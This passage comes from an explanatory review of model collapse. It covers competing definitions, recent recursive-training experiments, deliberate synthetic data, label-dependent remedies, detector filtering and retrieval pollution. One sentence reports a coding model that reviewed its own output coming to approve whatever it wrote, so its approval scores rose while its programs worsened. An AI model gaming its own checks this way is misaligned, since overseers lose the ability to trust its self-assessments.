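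The two papers also use the word "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications in *Position* and found eight definitions. Some researchers call any increase in error collapse, while others require the error to be catastrophic or to grow without limit. Others use the word for lost variance, extra data no longer helping as expected, distinct kinds of data merging or vanishing, rare data disappearing, or the appearance of things that never existed in the real data.

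Whether the same result counts as collapse can depend on the definition chosen. In one loop with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the leveling off was closer to avoiding collapse. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity in the OPT-125m loop eventually settled 12.5–50% above that of the first model, which would not count as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited growth.

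Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms of model collapse are easy to avoid, because developers keep their existing data and add to it. They take the loss of rare data more seriously, since a model's average score may not show it. Schaeffer was also a lead researcher on the accumulation paper, so the two papers aren't independent, but the argument about definitions still holds.

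### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments use larger models and measure more than average error. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations of training with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. In every generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Any decline therefore came from the data rather than from repeatedly fine-tuning the same copy.

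Rare language disappeared first. After ten generations, the most frequent quarter of sentence constructions kept 88% of its variety, while the rarest quarter kept 32%. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, as did sentences such as "It was Anna who called." Irregular verb forms fell by 43%, and by the third generation unusual ones had become regular, such as "wringed" for "wrung".

Guo and colleagues then tested two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random and did no better than keeping everything. The other chose those that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, being consistent and holding up when summarized. With this second filter, the models' accuracy on a test of combining familiar words in new ways rose from 34% to 41% over the ten generations, while without a filter it fell to 21%. Irregular verbs still declined by 15%, so filtering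 for quality protected sentence structure better than irregular forms.

Computer code can be checked more strictly, because a program either runs or doesn't. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four coding models on their own programs for five rounds. They compared training with no review, with fixed outside checks, such as whether Python could compile the program, and with the model scoring its own code. The table shows how often each model's attempts solved HumanEval+ test problems, using the best-performing check of each kind.

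| Model | Before the loop | No review | Fixed outside check | Model reviews itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |

Every model got worse under every kind of review. Song and colleagues argue that a training loop needs outside checks to stay stable, because a model that reviews its own work can come to approve whatever it tends to write. They prove that filtering has no effect if the reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to produce. In one loop, the model's approval scores rose while its programs got worse.

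The table doesn't clearly show that outside checks work better, though, since self-review did best for three of the four models. On another test, MBPP+, the unreviewed versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama beat both checked versions. The outside checks were also weak. Compiling raised the share of Qwen's training programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. None of the main comparisons tested whether programs gave correct results, as a careful developer would.

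In both experiments, models trained only on the previous generation's output, without fresh human data. Few developers would do this, so the results are better evidence of which features are fragile than of how fast a real model would decline.

Lundström-Imanov ran ten generations on C4, a corpus of ordinary web text, mixed with between 10% and 90% synthetic text. The logarithm of perplexity rose in proportion to the generation number times the square of the synthetic share. By that formula, a 10% share would raise perplexity by about 2% after ten generations, a 24% share by 11% and a 50% share by 57%. Roughly 24% of recent web pages contain some AI text, although many of those pages are only partly AI-written. The dependence on the square of the synthetic share agrees with the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, but the other errors in Lundström-Imanov's paper, described earlier, are a reason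 to wait for someone to repeat the result.

Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in real data reduces collapse in six kinds of statistical model. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions of human data aren't sufficient and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

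The closest thing to evidence at full scale is DeepSeek's V3 model, trained on web pages that turned out to contain many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 was still among the strongest open models of its time. But there is no version trained without those pages, so nobody can say whether they helped or hurt. They may well have helped, since the answers came from a stronger model than most of the web's authors had access to.

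### Using synthetic data on purpose

Developers also deliberately add large amounts of synthetic data, and often get better models. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small coding model, on filtered code from the web and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in the HumanEval test, more than many models several times its size. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite noisy pages from the C4 web dataset in cleaner styles. They reported that training on the rewrites alongside the originals made pretraining about three times faster.

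This differs from the loops that collapse in several ways. A rewritten page starts from a human document, so new facts and subjects keep coming in. The generator is often stronger than the model in training. The process usually runs once or twice, and developers throw out poor results. They can also check for specific problems. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* searched its rewritten documents for runs of ten words that also appear in benchmark questions, because this overlap could inflate test scores. The worst set had 5,991 such documents out of 10,546,863.

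Developers also try to counter the loss of variety directly. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia for generating synthetic data. Nvidia has also created sets of invented people whose characteristics match those of real populations, and used them in training its Nemotron models. Asking a model to write as a retired fisherman and then as a young accountant produces more varied text than giving it the same prompt twice. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data.

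These results show that AI text is not harmful simply because a machine wrote it, so Adobe did not necessarily make a technical mistake by leaving labeled AI images in Firefly's training data. But these developers all knew which items were synthetic, while a corpus builder who collects undeclared AI text does not know which texts are.

### Which remedies depend on true labels

A remedy fails because of false labels only if it uses the labels. Some of the best-supported ones don't.

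| Remedy | What the developer must know | Effect of a false human label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all existing data and add new data | That the human data is still there | None on the training procedure |
| Guarantee a fixed share of human data | Which items are human | The real share falls below the planned one |
| Give human items more weight | Which items are human | AI items get the extra weight too |
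| Remove items declared as AI | Which items people declared | Undeclared AI items stay in |
| Remove items that a detector flags | What trusted human text looks like | None, if the detector ignores declarations |
| Check the content | What a correct or useful item looks like | None |

Accumulation does not need labels, despite the objection from Myakala and colleagues mentioned earlier. Dey and Donoho point out that the procedure treats every item alike, which is true of the version that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested. The human data has to stay in the corpus, but nobody has to identify it. Accumulation is vulnerable to anything that excludes human text, such as a quality filter that scores AI prose higher or a budget that covers only a sample of the newest pages.

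Guaranteeing a fixed share of human data requires labels. If a developer plans for 20% human text but a quarter of that text is undeclared AI output, the real share is 15%. *Preventing Model Collapse* argues that the required share is higher than earlier work implied, which would leave less margin for this error. Using archives from before ChatGPT avoids most of the problem but excludes recent knowledge.

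Reweighting is the remedy most vulnerable to false claims of human authorship. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 items that suppliers say are human-made and 900,000 unlabeled items, 30% of which are AI-generated, and the developer counts each item labeled human ten times. If every label is true, the AI share of the training weight falls from 27% to about 14%. If 10% of the labels are false, the weighted share is about 19%. If 40% are false, it is about 35%, compared with 31% without weighting. Extra weight helps only when the items labeled human have a lower AI share than the rest, and a high price for human work gives people a reason to label AI content as human.

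Even accurate labels may not be enough. Dohmatob and colleagues show that reweighting removes the error floor they found only if the synthetic share of the data eventually shrinks toward zero. Halving the weight of AI items would lower the floor but not remove it.

### Filtering before training

The squared term in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula also shows how much filtering might help. In the earlier filtering example, removing the declared items lowers the error floor by about 34%. Adding the detector with 50% recall lowers it by 78% in total, and the one with 90% recall by about 99%. These estimates assume that undeclared AI items differ from human writing as much as declared ones do. Undeclared items that suppliers have edited heavily may do less harm.

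Few experiments filter out suspected AI text and train on the rest. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos tried a softer version in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). They trained a detector and used its scores to sample training data, so that passages it rated as human appeared more often. In loops with GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, this prevented collapse. It also improved the models if the mixture contained enough human text. Because the sampling relied on the detector's scores, falsely declaring a text human-written would have made no difference.

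Myakala and colleagues found no such benefit from filtering, because contamination had not reduced accuracy. But their synthetic text came from a single generation of models or from templates, so the test could not show damage that builds up over many generations.

The two results are consistent if filtering helps mainly when contamination is heavy and repeated. A developer deciding whether to filter a recent web crawl needs a test that trains two otherwise identical large models on that crawl, one with the suspected AI pages and one with those pages replaced by an equal amount of other text. The test should compare the models on rare facts and unusual language as well as average scores. No laboratory has published such a comparison.

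### Checking the content

Verification checks whether an item is good enough to learn from, regardless of who made it. A developer can run a program against tests, check a proof with software, or have a separate model score a passage, as Guo and colleagues did. Solutions that pass are useful even if they are mislabeled as human or AI-written. The checker should be independent of the model that wrote the data, so Guo and colleagues repeated their scoring with a model from a different family and got the same pattern.

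This works best where answers are right or wrong, and poorly for the material in many of the disputes described earlier. The Blanchard essays got past magazine editors, so a model that scores writing quality would probably have accepted them too, and an automatic filter can't easily call a registrar to check a wedding. Part of the value of memoirs, interviews and reporting is that somebody was there, so a check also has to establish where the text came from.

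Verification also does little to keep a corpus varied, since ten thousand correct solutions that use the same method would all pass. A strict quality filter may even raise the AI share, because people write a lot of muddled but informative text and models write very little of it. Developers who rely on verification would therefore still want some unusual text, and reliable signs of human authorship would help them find it.

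Filtering training data doesn't keep AI-written pages from reaching a finished model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added AI-written pages to a collection of search results. When these pages made up 67% of the collection, they made up more than 80% of the top ten results. The chatbot's answers stayed about as accurate as before, at 68–70%, so its users would have had no obvious reason to notice the change.
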